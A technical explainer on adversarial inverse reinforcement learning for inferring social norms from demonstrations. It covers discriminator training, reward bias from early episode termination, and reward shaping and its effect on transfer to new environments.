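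They tested the method on two simulated tasks, with 500 generated demonstrations for each. In the first, the waiter had to reach the kitchen, serve the nearest guest who wanted something and keep away from the others. In the second, a supply car followed a marathon runner and had to go to a supply point if the runner stopped there, but stay away if the runner passed by. The trained waiter behaved much like the expert. The trained supply car helped as often as the expert and came to intrude only rarely, though the expert never intruded.

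Guo and colleagues also compared the method with three older IRL algorithms. With only one supply point, all four learned to help every time, but maximum entropy IRL and a maximum-likelihood method never learned to stay away. With five guests or supply points, these two were too slow to include. The third algorithm, Bayesian IRL, worked adequately for the party but did worse with the runner. It was faster than the new method at the sizes tested, although its running time grew exponentially.

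The speed advantage matters less for AIRL, whose neural networks can take the context as an extra input without listing every combination. Guo and colleagues' assumptions about context are more important. They assume that the agent observes the context directly, so their waiter knows which guests are thirsty. A real waiter would have to infer this from an empty glass or a glance. The designer also has to decide which variables count as context, and one who knows to include thirst but not shirt colour already knows a good part of the norm. Guo and colleagues also assume that the agent's actions don't affect the context. This excludes norms such as "if you open the gate, close it", and it fits a real party poorly, because serving guests ends their thirst.

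### When demonstrators fall short

AIRL assumes that its demonstrators are optimal apart from random lapses, but real violations may follow a pattern. Neighbours may cut through the garden whenever the owner is away, or because nobody told them about the norm. Maximum entropy methods then treat the violations as evidence that the norm is weak. In the three-route example, one crossing in ten gave a penalty of about 3.5. If half the neighbours cross, the estimate falls to 1.3. Without discounting, the two extra steps needed to go round lower the total reward by 2, so an agent that simply maximises this reward will cross the garden every time. The same happens whenever more than a third of the neighbours cross.

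One remedy is to remove the violations from the data, as Scobee and Sastry's method requires. Whoever does this must already know the norm, and removing the violations also removes the evidence that would have limited the size of the penalty.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) offer a way to keep data from imperfect demonstrators without modeling how people make mistakes. For each demonstrator, someone declares an upper limit on how far the demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible. The method keeps the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with all of these limits.

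Suppose one neighbour never crosses the garden and another crosses half the time. If the first is optimal, the penalty c for crossing must be at least 2. If the second falls short of optimal by at most 1 on average, c can be at most 4. Together these limits put c between 2 and 4. The upper limit here comes from the neighbour who violates the norm, and could not be found from compliant neighbours alone.

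Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the right one even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that their combined behaviour rules out the wrong rewards. They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals to other cells, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best score under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL. The result was similar in a language model experiment in which each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool. The learned scores ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

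The method's weak point is the declared limits, because a limit that is too strict excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits by starting loose and tightening them gradually. That is reasonable for a task with a measurable score, but it is unclear what score to use for a norm. The feasible set also includes useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse.

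### Sorting by person and by value

Demonstrators may also differ in what they want. If the recordings mix people who like shade with people who like sun, a single reward will describe neither group well. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, show that labels for each person are not always necessary. They shuffled 20 walks through a 6 by 6 grid, half from a simulated walker who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks, neither of whom could enter the water. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which type of walker produced each walk and refitting each type's preferences, and it forbids an unvisited tile if doing so makes all the walks together more probable. It recovered the water tiles without labels, but it also forbade several ordinary tiles that neither walker had any reason to visit.

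Sorting demonstrations by value is harder, because one walk can reflect speed, comfort and respect for privacy at once. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses comparisons in which experts state how much better one trajectory serves a given value than another. A neural network learns a reward for each value from these comparisons. IRL then uses each agent's behaviour to estimate how much weight the agent gives each value.

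They use a choice between three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, to explain why comparisons are needed. If someone always picks *a*, we learn that *a* is better than *b* and *c*, but not which of those two is worse. Similarly, ten walks along the top row don't show whether the garden is worse than the mud. A comparison of the two can show this directly, without anyone having to trespass.

Both tests were simulations. In one, firefighters weighed professionalism against proximity, which here means saving as many people as possible. In the other, drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network based on sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

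| | Firefighters | Route choice |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,200 states | 714 road segments |
| Comparisons for each value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Correct preferences with learned value rewards and known weights | At least 98.7% | 100% |
| Correct preferences with learned value rewards and learned weights | At least 99.2% | At least 95.0% |
| Largest error in a learned weight | 0.002 | About 0.22 |

The large error in the last row came from a driver who gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The algorithm estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also save fuel, so different weights lead to almost the same routes, and behaviour alone is not enough to separate sustainability from efficiency. Norms can overlap in the same way. If the private tile is also the muddiest, the recordings don't show whether people avoided it because it was private or because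 it was muddy.

These accuracies are probably close to a best case. The simulation calculated the comparisons exactly from the true rewards, whereas people would have to estimate them, and making thousands of graded judgements for each value would be a lot of work. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also gave the second stage the agents' actual policies instead of a finite set of recordings, and they assumed that everyone understands each value the same way.

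### A checklist for the dataset

1. Coverage of contexts. List the conditions that might switch the norm on or off, and count the recordings for each combination of them. If the gate was open only on Sundays, the data cannot separate a norm about gates from a norm about Sundays. Count roles too. In a further experiment by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, new agents picked up a prohibition that applied to everyone even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve obligations tied to a role, partly because few agents held each role.

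2. Situations in which a violation would have paid. For each suspected prohibition, count the recordings in which breaking it would have saved the demonstrator something, and note how much. With γ = 0.9, walking four steps around the garden shows only that the penalty exceeds 1.71, while walking ten steps around it shows that the penalty exceeds 5.1. If the count is low, change the environment before recording more. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that chooses which environment to request demonstrations in next, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its rivals. It assumes known features and a near-optimal expert. No number of demonstrations in an environment reveals the reward of a state that is unreachable there.

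3. Agreement between demonstrators. Among the people who could have gained from a violation, compare the number who complied with the number who didn't. Oren and Meneguzzi accept a norm when this ratio exceeds a threshold that the designer sets. Before pooling the data, check who the violators were and when they acted. If they are all gardeners, the norm has an exception. If they all come from one street, there may be two communities with different norms, and one reward will not serve both.

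## Training the discriminator and the policy

AIRL alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy. Each update changes what the other model trains on, which causes most of the method's practical difficulties.

### From classifier to reward

For a transition from state s to state s′ by action a, the discriminator outputs the probability that the transition came from the expert:

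D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s)).

Here f is the learned score, a reward term plus a shaping term, and π(a|s) is the learner's current probability of taking the action. Since 1 − D equals π / (exp f + π), the denominators cancel when we divide one by the other:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a,s′) − log π(a|s).

AIRL uses the discriminator's log-odds as the policy's reward. Gleave and Toyer point out that this is the sum of two rewards already common in GAN training, log D and −log(1 − D).

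Averaged over the actions the policy takes, −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy H. The expected total reward is therefore

E Σₜ [ f − log π ] = E Σₜ [ f + H(π(·|sₜ)) ],

which is the objective of a soft-optimal agent whose reward is f. The policy update is thus ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning on the current score.

### One state with two actions

Suppose that at the start tile the neighbours go up 80% of the time and down 20%, while an untrained learner goes each way half the time. Suppose also that f equals the logarithm of the neighbours' probabilities, which is the best score the discriminator can find here.

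| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Learner's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| D | 0.615 | 0.286 |
| Policy's reward, f − log π | 0.47 | −0.92 |

The learner gets a positive reward for going up and a negative reward for going down, so it goes up more often. Once its probabilities reach 0.8 and 0.2, D is 0.5 for both actions and both rewards are zero. If it overshoots to 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is −0.12 for going up and 0.69 for going down, so it starts going up less often. A learner that always went up would average −0.22, the same as one that tossed a coin. Matching the neighbours averages zero, the highest average possible. With f alone as the reward and no entropy term, the best policy would be to go up every time.

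When there are several states, the best f also depends on how often the learner and the expert visit each one. For action a in state s, it equals log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy, plus the log of the ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's visits to s. If the learner visits a state twice as often as the expert does, f is 0.69 lower for every action there than it would be if they visited equally often. When the visits match, the second term is zero and f equals log π_E(a|s), which is the soft advantage if the expert is soft-optimal.

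Kang notes that this result holds only if the learner has matched the expert and f is flexible enough to represent the log-probability. He stresses that f then contains nothing beyond the expert's action probabilities. Recovering a reward from f requires further assumptions about the reward and the dynamics.

### How close this is to maximum entropy IRL

Maximum entropy IRL changes f in the direction

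E_expert[∇f] − E_f[∇f],

added up over time steps. The first average is over the demonstrations and the second is over the transitions that a soft-optimal agent for f would make. Training the discriminator as a classifier changes f in the direction

E_expert[(1 − D)∇f] − E_learner[D∇f].

A gradient step on the discriminator and a gradient step in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning both raise the learned reward f on the expert's transitions and lower it on others. The two steps are the same, up to a factor of two, if the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere and the policy is already optimal for f.

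The two-action example shows that the second condition is not enough by itself. If the learner chooses by coin toss and f is log 0.5 for both actions, the maximum entropy gradient is +0.30 for up and −0.30 for down, and the discriminator's gradient is exactly half of that. If f is instead 0 for both actions, the learner is still optimal for f and the maximum entropy gradient is unchanged. But D is now 0.67, and the discriminator's gradient is −0.07 for up and −0.27 for down. This gradient lowers the score of up, the neighbours' favourite action, because the classifier cannot be accurate until exp f is on the scale of a probability.

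Gleave and Toyer prove that the gradients match in deterministic environments without discounting, provided that f is the soft advantage of some reward. Training does not guarantee that f has this form, so they treat the theorem as intuition for why AIRL often works, not as a proof that it converges. They also note that people routinely use AIRL with discounting, even though the theorem assumes none.

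Kang traces the gap to the step from whole trajectories to single transitions. For a whole trajectory, the log-odds are

Σₜ [ f(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] + constant,

because the start state and the dynamics have the same probabilities under both models and cancel. AIRL takes one term of this sum and uses it as the log-odds of one transition. That is a local approximation. An exact classifier for single transitions would have to take into account every time and every history that could produce the same transition.

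The gradient depends on how often a transition would occur under the optimal policy for f, which is hard to calculate. AIRL approximates this frequency with exp f multiplied by how often the current learner reaches the state and the dynamics then lead to s′. The two agree once training has succeeded, but may be far apart before then. Kang adds that the trajectory formula is itself "myopic" when the dynamics are random, because it favours trajectories with a high total score, whereas a soft-optimal agent judges an action by its average consequences.

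So the theory describes where training should end up, and says much less about whether it will get there.

### The training loop

Fu and colleagues give the algorithm in eight lines. With the practical details filled in, it runs as follows.

1. Split the demonstrations into transitions (s, a, s′), and start with a random policy and a random f.
2. Run the current policy in the simulator and store its transitions.
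3. Draw equal numbers of expert and learner transitions, and look up the current policy's probability π(a|s) for each. This includes the expert's actions, which the learner may never have taken.
4. Update f by logistic regression, with f − log π as the log-odds. The loss is −log D for expert transitions and −log(1 − D) for the learner's.
5. Recalculate the reward f − log π for the learner's transitions with the updated f.
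6. Update the policy to increase its total reward.
7. Return to step 2, and stop when the discriminator can no longer separate the two sources and the learner's behaviour has settled. Save the reward term and the shaping term separately.

The discriminator's average loss indicates how well it distinguishes expert transitions from the policy's. The loss is log 2, or about 0.69 per transition, when the discriminator can do no better than guess, and it approaches zero when the discriminator separates the two perfectly. A loss of 0.69 doesn't prove that the policy matches the expert, however, because a discriminator that has learned nothing can also produce it.

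Anyone implementing this should check the sign of the reward, because the wrong sign trains the learner to look as unlike the expert as possible. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that some papers, including the original GAIL paper, use D for the probability that a transition did not come from the expert. Fu and colleagues print the trajectory version of the reward with the opposite sign in their background section.

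The training loop has changed little since 2017. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026), for example, uses the same discriminator and loop.

### Choosing the settings

Orsini and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on training settings. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten continuous control tasks, varying over 50 design choices. They gave the learner 11 demonstrations per task and scored each configuration by how well and how quickly it imitated them. They did not score the learned reward, so their advice applies only partly to learning norms.

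In their experiments, including AIRL's log π(a|s) term in the discriminator significantly hurt performance. Someone tuning only for imitation would therefore remove the term, but f could then no longer be read as the expert's log-probability. A project that needs the reward has to keep the term and accept some loss in imitation performance.

Fu and colleagues optimised the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. They collected 10,000 steps per update for the tasks with moving bodies and 2,000 for the pendulum. TRPO discards its data after each update, so it needs many steps. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report that GAIL can need 25 million steps with TRPO and about 10 million with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later method of the same type. Their algorithm reuses old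 data and cut the number of steps by a factor of ten on average. Orsini and colleagues also found that three algorithms that reuse data needed far fewer steps than PPO. Two of the three have deterministic policies and so provide no π(a|s). The third, soft actor-critic (SAC), is therefore the natural choice for AIRL when simulation is slow, and PPO is the natural choice when it is fast.

The entropy weight needs care because many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, and the reward already contains one unit of entropy. In the two-action example, an extra bonus with a weight of 0.1 would make the learner go up 78% of the time instead of 80%, and a weight of 1 would reduce this to 67%. The discriminator can't correct the error, since f is already right. Fu and colleagues set their entropy weight to 0.1 for Ant, Swimmer and Half-Cheetah and to 1.0 for a maze.

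Their networks were small, with two layers of 32 units for the policy, two layers for the shaping term, and a linear function for the reward term. A linear reward can be a poor choice for a norm. If the state consists of map coordinates, a linear function gives the middle tile of a row the average of its two neighbours' scores, so it cannot single out a garden in the middle for a penalty. It can if the state includes an indicator for "garden". Orsini and colleagues found that the size of the policy network mattered little, but that larger critics, the networks that estimate future reward, did significantly better.

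They also found that rescaling the inputs to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. It helped in some environments and hurt in others, so it has to be tested in each one. A discount factor between 0.97 and 0.99 worked well on every task.

Published results give conflicting guidance on how to balance the two updates. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, the best learning rate for the discriminator could be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which works with language models, reports that with one discriminator update per policy update, the discriminator lagged behind and its reward became noisy and easy to exploit. Its method therefore makes several discriminator updates per policy update. The right balance probably depends on how easily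 expert data can be told apart from the policy's. Watching the loss and slowing down whichever model is pulling ahead is better than copying a ratio from another domain.

### Keeping old samples

A discriminator can lose what it learned earlier if its negative examples come only from the learner's latest behaviour. Fu and colleagues describe this as the reward "forgetting" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes it difficult to train a new policy from scratch on the final reward. They mitigate the problem by including the learner's samples from the previous 20 iterations as negative examples.

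Norm learning is especially vulnerable to this. The penalty on the garden tile comes entirely from the learner's own early crossings. If the last crossing is in iteration 50, the 20-iteration window contains none from iteration 71 onwards, and nothing then keeps f low on that tile as the network continues to change. The learner keeps complying, but the saved reward may no longer contain the penalty. Keeping a permanent store of early violations and including some in every batch is a simple precaution, though Fu and colleagues do not test it.

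Old samples also introduce a bias. If the learner now matches the neighbours, going up 80% of the time and down 20%, but half of its stored samples date from when it went each way equally often, the formula still uses the current probabilities. The best discriminator then gives +0.21 for going up and −0.56 for going down, which pushes the learner to go up more often than the neighbours do. Kostrikov and colleagues, whose discriminator trains on all past data, explain that an exact correction would reweight each sample by how likely the current policy is to produce it. These weights are hard to estimate and vary a lot, and their algorithm worked well without them. That is reassuring for imitation, but it may not carry over to reward learning, because their discriminator had GAIL's form and was not used to recover a reward.

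### A discriminator that separates the data too easily

At the start of training, the learner behaves nothing like the expert, so the discriminator can quickly learn to output a D close to 1 on the demonstrations and close to 0 on everything the learner does, which brings its loss near zero. A D of 0.001 gives a reward of −6.9. If nearly every transition receives a reward close to this, the rewards don't distinguish slightly better actions from worse ones, and the learner's behaviour stops improving.

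The data may also be the cause. If the neighbours' recordings come from a camera and the learner's from a simulator, the discriminator can separate them by sensor noise alone, and f then describes the noise rather than the garden. Keeping some demonstrations out of training makes it possible to check for memorisation, which has occurred if D is high on the demonstrations used for training and low on the others.

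The standard remedy is to restrict the discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues add a gradient penalty, which discourages outputs that change sharply with small changes in the input. Orsini and colleagues compared seven such regularisers. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify a difference, performed best overall, but dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from supervised learning, often did as well. The easier tasks needed no regulariser. Earlier papers had often tested only on easy tasks, so their claims for particular regularisers deserve some scepticism.

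*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on improving the discriminator and neglected the formula that turns its output into a reward. If the expert visits a state-action pair twice as often as the learner, AIRL's formula gives a reward of +0.69, and if the expert visits it half as often, the reward is −0.69. GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), gives 1.10 and 0.41 in the same two cases, so even a pair that the learner overuses gets a positive reward. The paper uses meta-learning to search for a formula that keeps training stable, scoring each candidate by how far the trained policy is from the expert.

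Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's reward formula did best when the demonstrations came from a trained agent, and GAIL's when they came from people. The result for human demonstrations comes from only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. Still, it suggests that most published tuning advice, which comes from work with artificial demonstrators, may not apply to norm learning, where the demonstrators are usually human.

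### Reward bias when episodes end early

Many environments end an episode when the agent reaches a goal or fails, and most implementations treat all later reward as zero. Kostrikov and colleagues showed that the reward's sign then matters as much as which behavior it favors. If the reward is positive at every step, the agent does best by never ending the episode, and if it is negative at every step, the agent does best by ending the episode as soon as possible.

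Their example has a first state, a second state and a goal, and the expert visits them in that order. A learner trained with the reward −log(1 − D) can instead go from the first state to the second, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal. Stepping back earns almost nothing because the expert never does it, but the learner collects the reward for the first step twice. With γ = 0.99 and natural logarithms, the discounted return is 2.44 for the loop and 1.78 for the direct route.

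AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, so it would penalise the step back heavily. But it is also biased early in training, when the discriminator can distinguish almost all of the learner's behaviour from the expert's and most rewards are therefore negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that learners commonly end the episode early to avoid further penalties.

In the garden grid, this bias favours trespassing. Suppose each step carries a penalty of about 2 at this stage. Walking round the garden takes four steps, for a total penalty of 8, while crossing it takes two steps, for a total of 4. The learner will cross until the discriminator adds a penalty of more than 4 to the garden tile.

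The rule for ending episodes can also make an agent comply with a norm that the learned reward does not capture, and this error is harder to notice. Suppose the simulator ends the episode whenever the agent enters the garden, and the learned reward is positive everywhere. The agent then collects more reward by staying out of the garden, even if the reward function does not penalise entering it. Gleave and Toyer cite a similar case in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. A fixed positive reward at every step is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent. A designer can test for this by training an agent on a constant reward of the same sign. If that agent also complies, the rule for ending episodes may explain the compliance.

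The usual symptom of reward bias is that the learner's episodes are much shorter or longer than the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues address this by adding an absorbing state, a virtual state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other. If the experts tend to finish quickly, the absorbing state gets a high reward. Orsini and colleagues found that without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other reward formulas in environments with variable episode lengths. With absorbing states, that advantage disappeared, which means much of its apparent success at imitation had come from reward bias.

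AIRL's original loss covers only the steps before an episode ends, so AIRL can't learn a reward for the absorbing state unless transitions into and within that state are added to both the expert and policy data. For comparing algorithms, Gleave and Toyer recommend the simpler solution of making every episode the same length. In the garden grid, every episode could last 20 steps, and a walker who reached the goal early would stay there until the end.

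### Drifting rewards

Even when the discriminator is well balanced, the reward it gives the policy keeps changing during training. *Stage Light is Sequence²* (2026), which uses AIRL to control stage lighting, describes how this can destabilise training. The scale of the reward drifts, and the critic's estimates of future reward become outdated. The policy then updates in the wrong direction, which degrades the reward model because it depends on the policy's probabilities and samples. When this happens, the policy is likely to improve for a while and then suddenly get worse, with the critic's errors rising before the decline.

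*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses two safeguards during training. It stores both expert and learner samples across iterations, and it clips rewards to a fixed range. Clipping hardly improved results with AIRL's reward formula in Orsini and colleagues' control tasks, so it is worth trying only if extreme rewards appear.

*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) notes that even stable training does not guarantee a correct reward, and adds a supervised loss for cases where some true rewards are known. The total loss is (1 − β) times the adversarial loss plus β times the supervised one, with β set to 0 when no true rewards are available. For a norm, this would let a designer label a few transitions into the garden as violations and have the discriminator learn the rest.

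In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) recommend considering non-adversarial methods first because adversarial training is unstable. They tuned a range of algorithms automatically in the same set-up, so the advice doesn't simply reflect careless tuning of the adversarial ones. But it concerns imitation, so it applies less to a project that needs to learn a reward.

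### Pretraining

Orsini and colleagues found that starting with a policy trained by behavioural cloning, to shorten the difficult early phase, brought surprisingly little overall gain on most tasks. The pretrained policy deteriorated quickly because its first updates followed a randomly initialised critic and discriminator.

In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) bound the gap between the expert's score and the learner's by a sum of terms, including one for the error in the initial policy and one for the error in the initial reward. Behavioural cloning reduces the policy error but leaves the reward error unchanged.

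To fix this, they also pretrain the reward, which takes almost no extra computation. The log-probability of the expert's action is a shaped version of the true reward, and shaping doesn't change the difference in value between any two policies. They train a policy π_BC by behavioural cloning and use log π_BC(a|s) as the initial reward. Applied to AIRL, this would mean starting with f = log π_BC and π = π_BC. The policy's reward f − log π is then zero for every action, and the first updates no longer follow a random reward.

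The experiments covered eight simulated control tasks, with three runs each. The method learned at least as fast as the best earlier methods on all eight, and on four of them it came close to the expert with significantly fewer interactions. When only the policy was pretrained, learning was about as slow as with no pretraining, and it was unstable on two tasks. The proof covers only small, discrete problems, and the experiments did not include AIRL in the comparison.

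For norm learning, pretraining has a drawback that these experiments could not reveal. The cloned policy has no data on the garden tile, so the initial reward there is arbitrary. A learner that already copies the neighbours rarely enters the tile, so training may never produce the violations needed to correct that reward. Starting some episodes on the garden tile would produce them, and can be done in a simulator where it does no harm.

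### Public code

The most convenient starting point is *imitation*, an open-source Python library that implements AIRL, GAIL and behavioural cloning on top of the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3. By default it raises an error if episodes vary in length, which guards against the termination bias. Its companion set of test environments, *seals*, which Gleave and Toyer cite, uses fixed-length episodes for the same reason. Xu and colleagues published their co-pretraining code on GitHub as CoPT-AIL, under the account LAMDA-RL. This is research code for a related method, so using it for AIRL would require replacing its reward update with the discriminator described here.

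## Choosing a reward that survives a change of environment

Before training, the designer chooses whether the reward can depend on the action or only on the current state. This choice largely determines how well the learned reward works in a changed environment.

### Why the plain score copies the expert

In the simplest version of AIRL, the score f is a single network that takes a state and an action. After successful training it equals log π_E(a|s), the log-probability of the expert's action. Suppose a new agent trains on this score under different dynamics, with the usual entropy bonus. The soft-optimality equations become

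Q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

Setting V to zero in every state solves both equations, because the expert's action probabilities sum to one and the logarithm of one is zero. Kang proves that equations of this form have only one solution when γ is below 1, so the agent's policy, exp(Q − V), equals π_E. This policy doesn't depend on the dynamics, so in each state the agent chooses actions with the same probabilities as the expert, even if those actions now lead somewhere else.

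Re-optimising on the plain score thus uses a lot of computation to copy a policy. A smaller entropy bonus changes the resulting policy. At a junction where the expert goes each way half the time, f is −0.69, while in a corridor with only one move it is 0. An agent with no entropy bonus will therefore prefer corridors to junctions, whether or not the expert cared about either.

### Reward shaping

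The plain score behaves this way because it mixes the expert's reward with information about the training environment. Reward shaping describes the mixture precisely. It means adding a term to the reward for each transition,

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, called the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Designers use shaping deliberately to speed up learning. If Φ rises towards the goal, the agent gets a hint at every step instead of a single reward at the end.

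The hints don't change which policy is best. Over a long sequence of states, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and discounting makes the two cancel. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the start state, and every policy receives that same amount. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that any other addition to the reward may change it without further assumptions about the environment. Gleave and Toyer extend the first result to soft-optimal policies. They also point out that doubling every reward leaves a strictly optimal policy unchanged but makes a soft-optimal one less random.

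Demonstrations fit the true reward and all its shaped versions equally well. The plain score is one of those shaped versions, and when the dynamics are deterministic, its shaping potential is the expert's value function.

### A three-state example

Fu and colleagues use an environment with three states, S, A and B, to show how shaping causes harm when the dynamics change. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A or B, the only move is back to S. The true reward is +1 for returning from A, −1 for returning from B, and zero otherwise. There is no discounting, so the best policy is to loop through A forever.

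Now add a shaping term with a potential of 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B.

| Move | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a from S | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Action b from S | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Return from A | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A loop through A still earns 1 and a loop through B still loses 1, so both rewards produce the same behaviour. But the shaped reward is given for the actions taken at S, and no longer for the places they lead to.

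Suppose someone then swaps the two actions, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. An agent trained on the shaped reward still takes a for +1 and returns from B for 0. Each loop earns +1 under the learned reward but −1 under the true reward. If A were a public path and B a private garden, the agent would trespass on every loop, and its learned reward would not reveal the problem.

Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping preserves the best policy under all dynamics when it uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches. With the reward calculated that way, action a would earn −1 after the swap and the agent would change to b. The harm comes from writing the shaped reward as a function of state and action, which fixes each action's old destination in the reward. A network that takes the action as an input can easily learn such a reward, because in a deterministic training environment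 an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state.

### Splitting the score in two

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to build the shaping into the discriminator and keep it apart from the reward:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward term and h is a learned potential, which is meant to absorb everything that depends on the dynamics.

The form of f is right for this when the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic. The soft advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same three parts. Under the conditions described below, training that reaches its optimum gives

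g(s) = r(s) + constant

h(s) = V(s) + constant.

The two constants are linked. Kang shows that if h is too high by k everywhere, g is too high by (1 − γ)k.

In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, a soft-optimal expert chooses A about 86% of the time. In the intended solution, g equals the true reward, and h is 5.54 at S, 5.99 at A and 3.99 at B.

| Transition | Plain score f | Reward term g(s) | Shaping term γh(s′) − h(s) |
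|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| S to B | −1.95 | 0 | −1.95 |
| A to S | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| B to S | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The plain score is zero at both A and B, because an expert with only one possible move reveals no preference. The split restores the difference between A and B in g. After the swap, an agent trained on the plain score goes to B 86% of the time, while an agent trained on g goes to A 86% of the time.

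The shaping term is not enough by itself. Kang shows that if g may depend on the action, then for any h at all the choice

g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s)

gives the same f when the dynamics are deterministic. With h set to zero, g is the plain score again. The classification loss is identical for all these splits, so it gives training no reason to settle on the useful one. Restricting g to the state is what rules most of them out.

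A new agent in a changed environment should normally train on g alone. Adding h back would not change the best policy, provided the code evaluates h at the state the agent reaches, but h reflects how good each state was under the old dynamics. If someone blocks the top row of the garden grid, the top left corner will still have a higher h than the start tile because it used to be closer to the goal, and this would draw early exploration towards a dead end.

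### Two theorems on state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues justify the restriction with two theorems about disentangled rewards. A reward is disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set.

The first theorem gives conditions under which a state-only reward is disentangled. Suppose that the true reward r depends only on the state, that the learned reward r′ does too, and that both lead to the same optimal policy in the training environment. If the training dynamics are also "decomposable", then

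r′(s) = r(s) + constant,

and the learned reward leads to the right policy under all other dynamics as well.

Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. The proof starts from two rewards with the same optimal policy, which differ by a shaping term γu(s′) − u(s) for some potential u. If neither reward depends on the action, their difference can't either, so every state that can follow s must have the same u. Linked states therefore have the same u, and since all states are linked, u is constant. Gleave and Toyer state the theorem only for deterministic dynamics, and later work has tightened its conditions further.

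The second theorem states the converse, that a learned reward which leads to the right policy under every possible dynamics must be a function of the state alone. The proof is the three-state example, in which a reward that depends on the action fails once the action leads to a different state. As printed, the theorem also rules out rewards that depend on the next state. That conflicts with Gleave and Toyer's proof that shaping by the state actually reached is harmless, so it is safer to apply the theorem only to rewards that depend on the action.

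Decomposability fails in some ordinary environments. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid where every action moves the agent to an adjacent tile. If we colour the tiles like a chessboard, each move leads to a tile of the other colour, so no white tile is linked to a black one. The garden grid has this problem unless the agent can sometimes stay where it is, for instance by walking into an outer edge.

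In that grid, let the start tile be black, which makes the corners and the garden white. Leaving aside the garden penalty, the true reward is −1 on every tile. With γ = 0.9, a learned reward of 0 on white tiles and −1.9 on black ones gives each route the same total as the true reward does, so training cannot distinguish the two. Suppose the new environment lets the agent stand still. Under the learned reward, walking round to the goal totals −3.44, but stepping to the nearest corner and staying there forever totals −1.9, so the agent never reaches the goal. Adding a "stay" action to the training environment, and recording demonstrators who could use it, removes the problem.

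It is less clear whether larger environments satisfy the condition. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments do, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard simulated robots or Atari games do.

Even the constant can cause problems if episodes can end early. When it makes every step's reward positive, the agent has a reason never to reach the goal, so re-optimisation needs fixed-length episodes, as training does.

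### The 2017 transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested the theory on small random problems with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The agent always started in state 1, and the true reward was 1 for taking any action in state 0. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward depended only on the state, but it recovered a shaped version when the learned reward could also depend on the action.

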